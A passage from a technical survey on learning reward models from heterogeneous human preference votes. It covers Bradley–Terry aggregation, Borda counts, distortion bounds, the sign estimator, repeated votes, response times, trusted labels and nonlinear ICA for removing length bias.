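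Suppose the larger group ranks long answers first and the smaller group doesn't. Choosing the larger group assumes that most annotators followed the instructions, but it may be that only the smaller group did. The win rates would be the same in either case. A few comparisons with known correct answers could show which group follows the instructions more closely, but that group's rewards would still include any bias that all annotators share.

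Matching groups across prompts can also be a problem. Suppose the developer recovers the groups separately for each prompt. If the shares are 70% and 30%, the developer can identify each group by its size on every prompt. But if both shares are 50%, the developer can't tell from anonymous votes which half on one prompt corresponds to which half on another. With 100 prompts, there are $2^{99}$ ways to match them. Features that affect everyone's rewards in the same way on all prompts, or several votes from the same people, can make it possible to match the groups.

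A developer who wants the population's average utility doesn't need to know which group is which, because the weighted average of the groups' rewards is the same in either order. But *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without restrictions on how people differ, anonymous votes don't determine that average either.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid choosing between groups by combining the models trained for each group into one. They minimize the most reward any group loses compared with having its own model. This is reasonable if the groups hold different values that all deserve respect. But if one group simply favours long answers, the method treats that bias as a preference to protect.

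## One anonymous vote per person

If the target is the average utility of a varied population, it doesn't matter which group is which. But if each person casts only one anonymous vote, the answer with the lower average utility can get most of the votes.

Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit and 25% prefer B to A by 4. The average gap is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so B is better on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people in the larger group vote for A 73% of the time and people in the smaller group 2% of the time, which gives A about 55% of all votes.

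Let $g$ be a person's utility for A minus their utility for B. The votes reveal

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(g)],$$

while the developer wants $\mathbb{E}[g]$. The two can point in opposite directions because $\sigma$ flattens out. Someone whose gap is 4 instead of 1 has four times as much at stake, but votes for their favourite 98% of the time instead of 73%. Working backwards from the 55% doesn't help. If everyone preferred A by 0.21, A would win just as often, and it really would be better on average. The votes on this pair therefore don't identify even the sign of the average gap.

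The example also assumes that we can compare utilities between people. Bradley–Terry measures each person's utility by how consistently they choose, so "prefers B by 4" only means that the person would pick B 98% of the time. A decisive person with little at stake looks the same as someone who cares a lot. The results below make the same assumption.

Averaging does avoid the ambiguity that arises because each person's choices determine their rewards only up to an added constant, which can differ between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's rewards so that the ranking doesn't depend on these constants. The average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally.

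### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's votes but is missing from the reward model's input. In one of its examples, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, using votes from its customers. Some votes are about whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes, most votes go against mentioning it, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers a high-income student's utility by 1 unit and raises a low-income student's by 10. Mentioning it would then raise average utility by 1.2 units, even though only 20% of customers prefer it.

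Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what standard preference learning recovers in such cases. With unlimited data and all pairs equally common, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards rank answers by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the alternatives:

$$BC(y_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j).$$

The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so answers that win more get higher rewards. If people always vote for the answer they value more, each person adds to an answer's score only the share of alternatives they like less. A student who can't afford college without the grant therefore counts no more than one who is mildly curious about it.

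A Borda count can also favour an answer that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three equally large groups of people who read summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If everyone votes according to Bradley–Terry, the medium summary wins 50.3% of the time against each of the others. It has the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility.

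Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda ranking is correct if people's deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example violates the second condition because information about aid divides students much more than ordinary advice does.

Unlike average utility, a Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. The paper that supplied the summary example estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. Showing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking in 306 of these questions, and the top option in 136.

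Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrationality as hidden context, along with differences in what people want, so an unmodelled bias looks like a hidden group. Suppose everyone really prefers A by 1, but a quarter of the votes come from people in a hurry, for whom B's greater length adds 5 to its perceived reward. These people vote as if they preferred B by 4, so A wins 55% of the time, as in the first example. Here, though, the majority choice is correct, because A is better for everyone.

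Siththaranjan and colleagues ran an experiment in which the hidden context was the criterion annotators had used. They took a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people had picked the more helpful answer in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of it by the opposite criterion, so that a model could no longer infer the criterion from the prompt. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The rate was 52% with helpfulness labels alone and 4% with harmlessness labels alone.

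Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each answer. Judging answers by the bottom of this range cut the rate to 13% in the better of two versions. This worked because the harmful answers scored differently on the two criteria. In the grant example, the bottom of the range would be the reward for high-income students, so this method would also leave the information out.

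### What no method can recover

In some populations, no method can rank answers by average utility, so the problem is not limited to the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always vote for the answer they value more. Suppose that in one population, half the people value B 3 units more than A and half value it 1 unit less. In another, half value B 1 unit more than A and half value it 3 units less. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the votes are evenly split in both.

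With Bradley–Terry voters, the strength of a preference affects the votes, but the impossibility still holds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends it to any model in which vote probabilities change continuously with utility. One of its proofs keeps the average preference fixed while making the votes less and less informative. Suppose everyone prefers A by 1. If instead 1% of people prefer A by 100 and everyone else is indifferent, the average gap is still 1, but A wins only 50.5% of the votes. If one person in 10,000 prefers A by 10,000 and the rest are indifferent, A wins 50.005%. No fixed number of votes is therefore enough to reliably detect the preference for A in every population with this average.

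Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, construct a population where even unlimited votes don't help, and calculate how much utility this can cost. Their utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person votes for $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent voting. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population.

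Suppose $\beta = 5$ and there is one special answer and many ordinary ones. Just under 20% of people give the special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest give the special answer 0 and all others 0.1. Against any ordinary answer, the special one gets 99% of the minority's votes and 38% of the majority's, which is half of all votes. The ordinary answers also tie with each other, so no method can do better than guess which answer is special. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers, the guess is almost always wrong, and the special answer's average utility is about 2.5 times what the method achieves.

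As the majority's utilities shrink towards zero, the ratio approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method using one vote per person can guarantee a lower distortion than this. The bound is 2.53 for $\beta = 5$ but only 1.08 for $\beta = 1$. When $\beta$ is small, people's utility gaps stay in the nearly linear part of $\sigma$, so the average of $\sigma$ across people is close to $\sigma$ of their average gap. Given unlimited votes, inconsistent voters therefore provide more information about average utility than consistent ones.

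The size of these ratios depends on where zero lies, which can't be determined from votes. If everyone valued every answer at 1 more, the votes in the example would be the same. The special answer would still be the best and still be impossible to find, but it would be only 1.11 times as good as the others.

For large $\beta$, the distortion of standard preference learning is at least about $\beta$, twice the minimum possible, and at most the square of that minimum. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in a majority of votes, achieves the minimum. This guarantee still holds when the trained model must stay close to the reference model, whereas the distortion of standard RLHF can then grow exponentially with $\beta$.

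Developers can get around these results either by collecting more data from each person or by assuming more about the population. The extra data could be a second vote or, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose, the time the person takes to respond.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's utilities for each answer are symmetric around the average. Its proof also needs the gap between a person's utilities for any two answers to be symmetric, so that as many people have a gap some amount above the average gap as have one the same amount below it. Symmetry for each answer doesn't guarantee symmetry for the gap, but normally distributed tastes satisfy both.

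Symmetry helps because each person whose gap is $t+e$ has a counterpart whose gap is $t-e$, where $t$ is the average gap between A and B. If $t$ is zero, the two people's chances of voting for A add up to 1, because $\sigma(e)+\sigma(-e)=1$. Both chances rise and fall with $t$, so A wins more than half of the votes exactly when it is better on average. For example, if half of the people prefer A by 4.5 and half prefer B by 3.5, the average gap is 0.5 and A wins 50.9% of the votes.

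Bradley–Terry can still get the ranking wrong in a symmetric population because people with strong preferences count for less. A counterexample in the paper has two features, which we can call accuracy and length. Half of the people have a weight of 2 on accuracy and −1 on length, and the other half have 0 on accuracy and 1 on length. The average weights are 1 and 0, so length shouldn't matter. But the first half have stronger preferences, so they count for less. If differences in accuracy and length are independent and standard normal, the fitted reward gives length almost a quarter as much weight as accuracy.

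The sign estimator instead chooses the reward whose ranking agrees with as many votes as possible, regardless of how large the reward differences are. A developer only has to change the loss function. With unlimited data and symmetric utilities, the estimator recovers the order of the average utilities, but not the distances between them. If utility is also a weighted sum of features that vary enough, it recovers the average weights up to a common scale, even though single pairwise votes don't identify the full distribution of tastes.

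Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's survey answers and asked how likely that person would be to prefer each answer in pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They then fitted feature weights to each simulated person and treated these as the true weights. The standard method's estimate of the average weights was off by an angle of 63°, and the sign estimator's by 41°. The standard estimate differed from the true average on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator. When they made the differences between people about 3.5 times as large, these shares rose to 18% and 11%.

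These populations didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement doesn't require it to hold exactly. But one language model simulated all 200 people, and on a typical pair of answers, two people differed by only 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing a given answer. A 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* reports that the method also predicts preferences better than the standard one on real feedback data. But nobody knows the average utilities behind real votes, so better predictions can't confirm that the method ranks answers by average utility.

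Symmetry rules out the construction by Gölz and colleagues, where a small minority is far above the average and a large majority slightly below it. It also rules out the population in which 1% of people care enormously and the rest not at all. It doesn't rule out the two populations in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, which are both symmetric. But votes can distinguish those two populations if voters make random errors, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. B would then win 61% of the votes in the first and 39% in the second, instead of half in both.

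Even in a symmetric population, the votes can be almost uninformative. If half the people prefer A by 11 and half prefer B by 9, A is better by 1 on average but wins only 50.005% of the votes. Aouad and colleagues therefore also assume that enough people have tastes close to the average and that the features meet some conditions. The estimator's error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the error takes about eight times as many votes.

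The sign estimator still gets the examples that began this section wrong. It picks A in the first, leaves out the grant, and prefers the medium summary, because these populations are all lopsided. A developer can sometimes detect that a population isn't symmetric, because averages can't form a cycle. If most votes favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, the symmetry assumption must be false. But a 55% win rate on a single pair is consistent with either a symmetric or a lopsided population.

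### When some of the variation is bias

If annotators are biased, the sign estimator works with their perceived utilities, so it ranks answers by average intended utility plus average bias. Biases that differ between people but average to zero don't change the ranking, as long as the perceived utilities remain symmetric, but a shared bias can. Suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one by 0.5 on average, but length adds an average of 1 to the long answer's perceived reward. If tastes and biases vary independently and symmetrically, the perceived gaps are also symmetric, as the estimator assumes. Most votes still go to the long answer, so the estimator gets the intended order wrong.

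If only some people have the bias, symmetry usually fails. Suppose everyone prefers the short answer by 0.5, but for 20% of them length adds 4 to the long answer's perceived reward. The long answer's average perceived utility is then higher by 0.3, but it wins only 49.6% of the votes, so the sign estimator chooses the short answer. This matches the intended preference, even though the estimator was designed to choose the answer with the higher average perceived utility. If 30% of people have the bias, the long answer wins 56% of the votes and the estimator chooses it, contrary to the intended preference.

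Each person has only one vote, however large the gap between the two options is for them. A strong bias in a few people therefore has little effect on the estimate, but the estimate also fails to reflect the needs of the low-income students. Counting votes equally helps if the strong feelings come from a bias and hurts if they reflect a real need, and the votes are the same in both cases.

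## Repeated votes, abstentions, response times and trusted labels

An even split of votes between two answers can come about in several ways. People may have changeable opinions and prefer A one day and B the next. Half of them may always prefer A and the other half always B. Or nobody may have a preference, and people pick at random because the form requires a choice. A developer would want to average out changeable opinions, might train separate models for people who firmly disagree, and could drop a pair on which nobody has a preference. One anonymous vote per person can't show which of these to do, but other signals can:

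| | A's share of the vote | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable opinions | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting split | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota, in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, cover these cases and every mixture of them with three numbers. A person's lean is the probability that they prefer A minus the probability that they prefer B, so it runs from −1 to 1. For each pair of answers,

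- $\mu$ is the average lean in the population;
- $\tau$ is lasting disagreement, the variance of the lean between people;
- $\alpha$ is the share of responses in which people have no preference.

Suppose people without a preference toss a fair coin when they have to choose. A's share of the vote is then $(1+\mu)/2$, which determines $\mu$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the other two numbers can take any non-negative values that satisfy

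$$\alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2.$$

If A wins 70% of the votes, $\mu$ is 0.4. The share without a preference could be anything up to 60%, and lasting disagreement anything from 0 to 0.84.

### Asking the same person twice

When two people disagree, the cause may be a difference between them or a passing whim. When one person gives two different answers to the same question, it can only be a whim. The gap between the two disagreement rates therefore measures lasting disagreement:

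$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If a vote for A is coded as +1 and a vote for B as −1, the product of two strangers' votes averages $\mu^2$. Two votes by one person share the same lean, so their product averages the square of the lean, which is $\mu^2+\tau$. The probability that two votes disagree is one half minus half of their average product, so the disagreement rate is $\tau/2$ higher between two strangers than between two votes by one person.

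Suppose two people disagree 40% of the time, and one person asked twice gives different answers 25% of the time. The gap is 0.15, so lasting disagreement is 0.30. In one population that fits these figures, half of the people pick A almost every time and the other half pick it 45% of the time. In another, 47% always pick A, 3% always pick B, and 50% have no preference and toss a coin. Repeats can't distinguish these populations, because answers from a coin toss look the same as answers from a changeable opinion.

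The theorem assumes that a person's second vote depends on their lean and not on their memory of the first vote. People who remember their first choice and stick to it will make lasting disagreement look too large, so it helps to wait before asking again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want language models to use memory, 10 participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference was slight, they did so in only 17 of 29, which is hardly distinguishable from chance.

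Many annotators are inconsistent in this way, not just a few careless ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at cases in PRISM, a feedback dataset, where the same annotator gave scores on two similar prompts. For the median annotator, the scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases. Some of the differences may be justified, since the prompts were not identical.

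Repeated votes can't reveal a shared bias. If everyone favors length equally, they favor it as much the second time as the first, and this shifts $\mu$ exactly as a real difference in quality would. A bias that varies between people adds to lasting disagreement, but so do differences in values. Saravanan and colleagues note that people may also disagree consistently because they understand the task differently.

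### Letting people abstain

If annotators can say that they have no preference, the share who do so is $\alpha$, and the share who choose A minus the share who choose B is $\mu$. In the example above, nobody in the first population would abstain, while half of the second would. Abstentions alone don't determine lasting disagreement, because an even split without abstentions could come from changeable opinions or from two groups with fixed opinions. Repeated votes and abstentions together determine all three numbers.

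Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated votes and a program that chooses whether to average out the disagreement, personalize the model or ask for more information. With single votes, the program did little better than guessing. Repeated votes let it detect lasting splits and abstentions let it detect missing preferences, but it chose reliably only when it had both.

Letting people abstain can also expose a shared bias in how they break ties. Suppose 40% of people have no preference between a long and a short answer, and the rest are evenly divided. If everyone without a preference picks the long answer when forced to choose, it wins 70% of the votes even though $\mu$ is zero. The paper proves that forced votes don't determine $\mu$ if the developer doesn't know how people break ties. With an abstain button, each answer gets 30%, and comparing this result with the forced votes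 would reveal the tie-breaking bias. But people who think the long answer is better won't abstain, so abstentions don't reveal a bias in their judgment.

With a single abstain button, the developer can't tell people who find the answers equally good from people who find them impossible to compare. Two separate buttons would distinguish them. If people are asked repeatedly and can abstain each time, the developer can also learn whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they lean one way when they do choose.

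### How many repeats average utility requires

Lasting disagreement measures how much people differ, but it isn't enough to rank answers by average utility. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person would have to vote on the same pair for such a ranking. They assume people vote according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a known level of consistency, and that utilities lie within fixed limits. The number of votes depends on $\Delta$, the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right.

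One method is to estimate each person's utility gap from their own votes and then average the estimates. The best estimate for someone who votes for A every time is infinite, so the method caps estimates at the largest gap allowed. The cap makes strong preferences look too weak on average. With $d$ votes per person, this error can be as large as about $1/\sqrt d$, and asking more people doesn't reduce it. The number of votes needed per person can therefore be proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the difference $\Delta$ quadruples it.

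Aiyer and Shao give three better methods, for which the number of votes grows only with $\log(1/\Delta)$, so halving the difference $\Delta$ adds a fixed number of votes. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

The better methods work because log-odds can be written as a series. If a person votes for A with probability $p$, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

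Here $p^k$ is the probability that $k$ votes in a row go to A. With $d$ votes per person, a developer can therefore estimate the first $d$ terms without bias, and the errors average out over many people. The missing terms shrink exponentially with $d$ because the bounds on utility keep $p$ away from 0 and 1.

One of the methods does this with a score. If a person chooses A in $W$ of $d$ votes, their score is $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$ and $H_0 = 0$. Someone who chooses A four times out of four gets 2.08 instead of infinity. In the earlier example, 75% of people prefer A by 1 and 25% prefer B by 4, so B is better by 0.25 on average. With one vote per person, the average score favours A by 0.11. The average first favours B at 14 votes per person.

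The series also helps explain why no method can do much better. With $d$ votes per person, the data determine only the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$. A second vote adds the average of $p^2$, which is why two votes are enough for lasting disagreement. But Aiyer and Shao construct pairs of populations that have the same $d$ averages and still prefer opposite answers on average. The difference in utility that can be hidden this way shrinks exponentially with $d$, but only because utilities are bounded. If preferences could be arbitrarily strong, no fixed number of repeats would be enough.

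Another method needs only a few votes from most people. It chooses the number of votes for each person at random and gives extra weight to the later terms to make up for people who stopped early. In one set of simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 votes per person on average, although a few people had to give many more.

Existing datasets rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Users cast fewer than three votes each on average, and they normally vote on new questions instead of repeating a comparison. The method also assumes that a person's votes are independent given their preferences, which is implausible when the person sees the same two answers fourteen times.

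### Response times

A developer can learn how strongly people feel from a single vote if the time they took is also recorded. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves this in the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology. A person's evidence starts at zero and changes randomly with an average drift of $v$, their utility for A minus their utility for B. They choose A when the evidence reaches a boundary $b$, and B when it reaches $-b$. The probability of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, so the choices follow Bradley–Terry. A stronger preference also leads to a faster choice.

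With $b = 1/2$, votes in the same population match the earlier figures. People who prefer B by 4 take about half as long to decide as people who prefer A by 1, so votes for B take 26% less time on average than votes for A. If everyone preferred A by 0.21 instead, A would win just as often, but votes for A and votes for B would take equally long.

Echenique and colleagues prove that if $b$ is known, exactly one smooth weighting of votes by response time makes a person's weighted vote equal $v$ on average, for every value of $v$. Quick votes get large weights, and very slow ones get weights near zero. The mean of all weighted votes is then an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap, even if each person votes only once and nobody knows how preferences vary.

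The developer doesn't have to know $b$ in advance, because response times reveal it. Votes depend only on the product of $b$ and $v$, but very quick responses become rarer as the boundary rises, so their frequency determines $b$. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, the same approach gives the average weights. With enough data, the developer can then find the answer with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general with one plain vote per person.

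The paper's test on real data used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Echenique and colleagues estimated each person's preferences from that person's own choices and took the average as the target. They tried to recover that average from samples of anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times was off by an angle of about 4°, compared with between 6° and 7° for plain Bradley–Terry, so both were close. Comparing two chatbot answers takes much more reading than choosing between sums of money, and standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times, so a direct test would need new data.

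The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious and so has the same boundary $b$. If boundaries vary, a hasty person with a weak preference can answer as quickly as a careful person with a strong one. The estimate of $b$ then settles at the lowest boundary in the population, and the estimated average gap can be wrong. The developer can estimate separate boundaries for known groups, such as users of different annotation tools, but can't determine each person's boundary from one response.

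Reading time causes another problem, because the model covers only the time a person spends weighing the answers. Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a reading time that is the same for everyone, but they leave varying reading times to future work. They suggest adding a feature to the drift to represent the added difficulty when long answers are harder to compare. If that feature is the difference in length, its weight will combine the effect of reading difficulty with any taste for length, and a developer worried about length bias needs to separate the two.

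Even perfectly measured response times would not reveal a shared bias. The drift is the utility gap the person perceives, so someone who is impressed by length will quickly choose a much longer answer.

### Rating answers against fixed thresholds

People may also differ more about some answers than about others. The model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives each answer a normal distribution of judged quality, with mean reward $r$ and spread $s$. The probability that A beats B is then

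$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling all means and spreads leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons leave the unit of the scale open as well as the zero point.

The two anchors that determine both are absolute ratings. Suppose annotators also say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and let $c_1 < c_2$ be the quality levels at which these thresholds lie. If the answer passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

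$$s = \frac{c_2-c_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = c_1 + s z_1.$$

For example, suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. An answer that 84% of people find acceptable and 50% find good has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69% find another answer acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its spread is 2, so people differ more about it. These ratings also remove the arbitrary constant that each prompt's rewards otherwise have, but only if "acceptable" and "good" mean the same thing on every prompt, so that the thresholds stay the same.

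Existing datasets often lack such ratings, so the paper's experiments used ratings generated by other AI models. The reward models were trained on MultiPref, the dataset of real annotators from the BA-DPO experiments. With ratings from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for plain Bradley–Terry and 73.2% for a model with means and spreads but no ratings. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the model with ratings scored 58.2% and Bradley–Terry 59.3%. It is unclear how much of the RewardBench gain came from the thresholds fixing the scale, because the ratings also added DeepSeek's judgments of which answers are good to the training data.

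The rater's opinions can include biases. If the rater likes long answers, more long answers pass both thresholds, and the formulas return a higher mean for them. This is also true of human raters, so thresholds determine the scale of the perceived reward but don't separate the intended preference from a shared bias.

### A few trusted labels beside many biased ones

To measure a bias that all annotators share, a developer needs judgments from a source without that bias. Expert labels are expensive, so a developer might have a few trusted labels and many cheap ones. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with trusted labels from people and cheap labels from an AI model, the "teacher".

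Having the teacher label pairs that experts have already labelled shows how far its choices differ from theirs. Suppose the teacher picks the longer answer in 73% of 10,000 pairs. On another 100 pairs, the teacher picks the longer answer 72% of the time and the experts pick it 55% of the time. Subtracting this 17-point difference from 73% gives an estimate that the experts would have picked the longer answer in 56% of the 10,000 pairs.

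This estimate is right on average if the 100 pairs are a random sample of the same kind of pairs. But its precision depends on the 100 expert labels, and more labels from the teacher hardly help. Frankel and colleagues prove that every unbiased correction of this type has such a limit, except in a special case where the two kinds of label carry perfectly correlated information. They therefore apply only a share $a$ of the correction. If the teacher's bias is $B$, the remaining bias is $(1-a)B$. When cheap labels are plentiful, the share that minimizes the expected squared error is

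$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2+V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the best fully corrected estimate.

Suppose the fully corrected estimate has a typical error of 5 points. If the bias is 17 points, the developer should apply 92% of the correction. If the bias is only 3 points, the developer should apply 26%, which leaves 2.2 points of bias but reduces the typical error from 5 points to 2.6. ABC-Align applies the same trade-off to the gradient, the direction in which each training step changes the model, and adjusts $a$ during training.

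In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on a dataset in which 5% of the pairs kept their human labels and a teacher labelled the rest. The teachers were smaller reward models that mostly disagreed with people over verbosity and formatting. PP-SSL, an earlier method, always applies the full correction. Accuracy on new human labels was as follows:

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
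|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling hurt performance once the teacher was poor, while ABC-Align always did better than human labels alone. In the last row, ABC-Align gained 5 points even though the teacher was an untrained model that agreed with people no more often than chance. Information from that teacher about people's preferences can hardly explain the gain, so part of ABC-Align's advantage probably has another cause, such as steadier training.

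The experiment also counts human labels as correct by definition. If the teacher adds 1.5 to the perceived reward of long answers and people add 0.5, a perfect correction reduces the trained model's bias to 0.5, and its accuracy on new human labels is as high as it can be. The method removes the difference between the two biases but leaves what they have in common.

Trusted labels can remove a shared bias if the experts don't have it. Ferrara and colleagues suggested using such experts to fix the overall level of bias, which ordinary votes can't determine. In the earlier example, Ana's log-odds for the long answer were 1.5 and Ben's were 0.5. Suppose an expert who doesn't favor length for its own sake has log-odds of 0.5. Then the long answer is better by 0.5, Ana's bias is 1, and Ben has none. In that model, enough votes by this expert on one pair determine the overall level of bias for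 the whole dataset, provided each annotator has the same bias on every prompt.

But the developer can't confirm from the votes that the expert is indifferent to length. If the expert prefers longer answers, the model will count that preference as quality, as happens with an unfair anchor question in a test. The developer has to justify the choice of expert with other evidence, such as how the expert was trained or what the expert was told to ignore.

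In some tasks, the trusted source can be a program instead of a person. Frankel and colleagues also trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using a program to check final answers. With checked answers for 5% of the problems and a teacher's scores for the rest, the model solved 72.1% of new problems, about 2 percentage points more than with PP-SSL. Because the program checks only the final answer, the length of a response can't affect the result. But such a program can't determine how long a good explanation should be, and many questions people ask chatbots have no answer it could check.

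## Hidden qualities of a text and a measured proxy for the bias

A program can count the words in an answer, but it can't directly measure how accurate or how padded the answer is. Suppose the intended preference is the developer's ordering of answers by quality, and both quality and bias depend on hidden factors of the text. The developer has the texts, the votes and a proxy such as word count, which tracks the bias but isn't identical to it. The texts alone don't identify the hidden factors. The proxy can let the developer, who still has to assume that the intended preference depends only on the factors independent of the proxy, recover those factors.

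### Undoing an unknown function

Nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA) studies problems of this kind. Hidden factors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ vary independently, and an unknown function $g$ turns them into an observation $x = g(z_1, \dots, z_n)$. The function is invertible, so different factor values always give different observations, and anyone who knew $g$ could recover the factors from the observation. The task is to recover them without knowing $g$. The order and units of the factors don't matter, so a method succeeds if each factor it recovers depends on exactly one true factor.

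Suppose texts have two factors, quality $q$ and verbosity $v$, which are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Their rescaled sum and difference are

$$a = \frac{q+v}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{q-v}{\sqrt2}.$$

The factors $a$ and $b$ are also independent and standard normal. If they were the true factors, every text could be generated by converting them back to $q$ and $v$ and then applying $g$. These two steps together are another invertible function, so both explanations produce the same distribution of texts. But they give different measures of quality. For example, two answers with a quality of 1 and verbosities of 1 and −1 have values of 1.41 and 0 for $a$. A reward model that used $a$ as its measure of quality would score the wordier answer higher, even though the two are equally good.

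If $g$ were linear, this would be a problem only for normal distributions, as Pierre Comon showed in 1994. When $g$ can be any invertible function, the problem affects every continuous distribution. We can stretch each factor until it is normal, mix the factors as above, and undo the stretching. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA is impossible without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues restated the result in 2019 for neural networks meant to separate the factors behind their data. For any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many alternatives fit the data equally well, and in each, every recovered factor mixes all the true ones.

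### A variable that shifts some of the factors

An auxiliary variable $u$ can resolve this ambiguity if it changes the distribution of the factors. Suppose half of the writers were told to be brief and the other half to be thorough, and we know which group wrote each text. Quality has a variance of 1 in both groups, but verbosity has a variance of 1 among the brief writers and 4 among the thorough ones. Quality and verbosity are still independent in each group. But among the thorough writers, $a$ and $b$ now have a covariance of $(1-4)/2 = -1.5$, so they can't be the independent factors.

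Two groups rule out this mixture but not every nonlinear one. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner proved in 2019 that $n$ factors are identifiable, up to their order and a separate transformation of each, if they are independent given $u$ and $u$ takes at least $2n+1$ values that change them in sufficiently different ways. Khemakhem and colleagues extended this approach in 2020 to a widely used type of neural network. For normal factors with means $\mu_i(u)$ and variances $\sigma_i^2(u)$, their variability condition uses the vector

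$$\lambda(u) = \left(\frac{\mu_1(u)}{\sigma_1^2(u)},\, -\frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2(u)},\, \dots,\, \frac{\mu_n(u)}{\sigma_n^2(u)},\, -\frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2(u)}\right).$$

There must be values $u_0, \dots, u_{2n}$ for which the $2n$ differences $\lambda(u_j) - \lambda(u_0)$ are linearly independent. Two factors therefore need five groups of writers.

A factor that doesn't change with $u$ adds only zeros to these differences, so the condition fails. This is a problem here because the developer hopes that quality doesn't depend on the proxy. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) recovers all such factors together, as a block.

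### Separating factors with a proxy

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, published in October, adapt this idea to reward models. An invertible function turns hidden factors $Z$ into a text, which here means a prompt together with an answer. The developer also observes a proxy $S$, such as the answer's length. The factors fall into two blocks:

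- $Z_S$, the spurious factors, which depend on the proxy;
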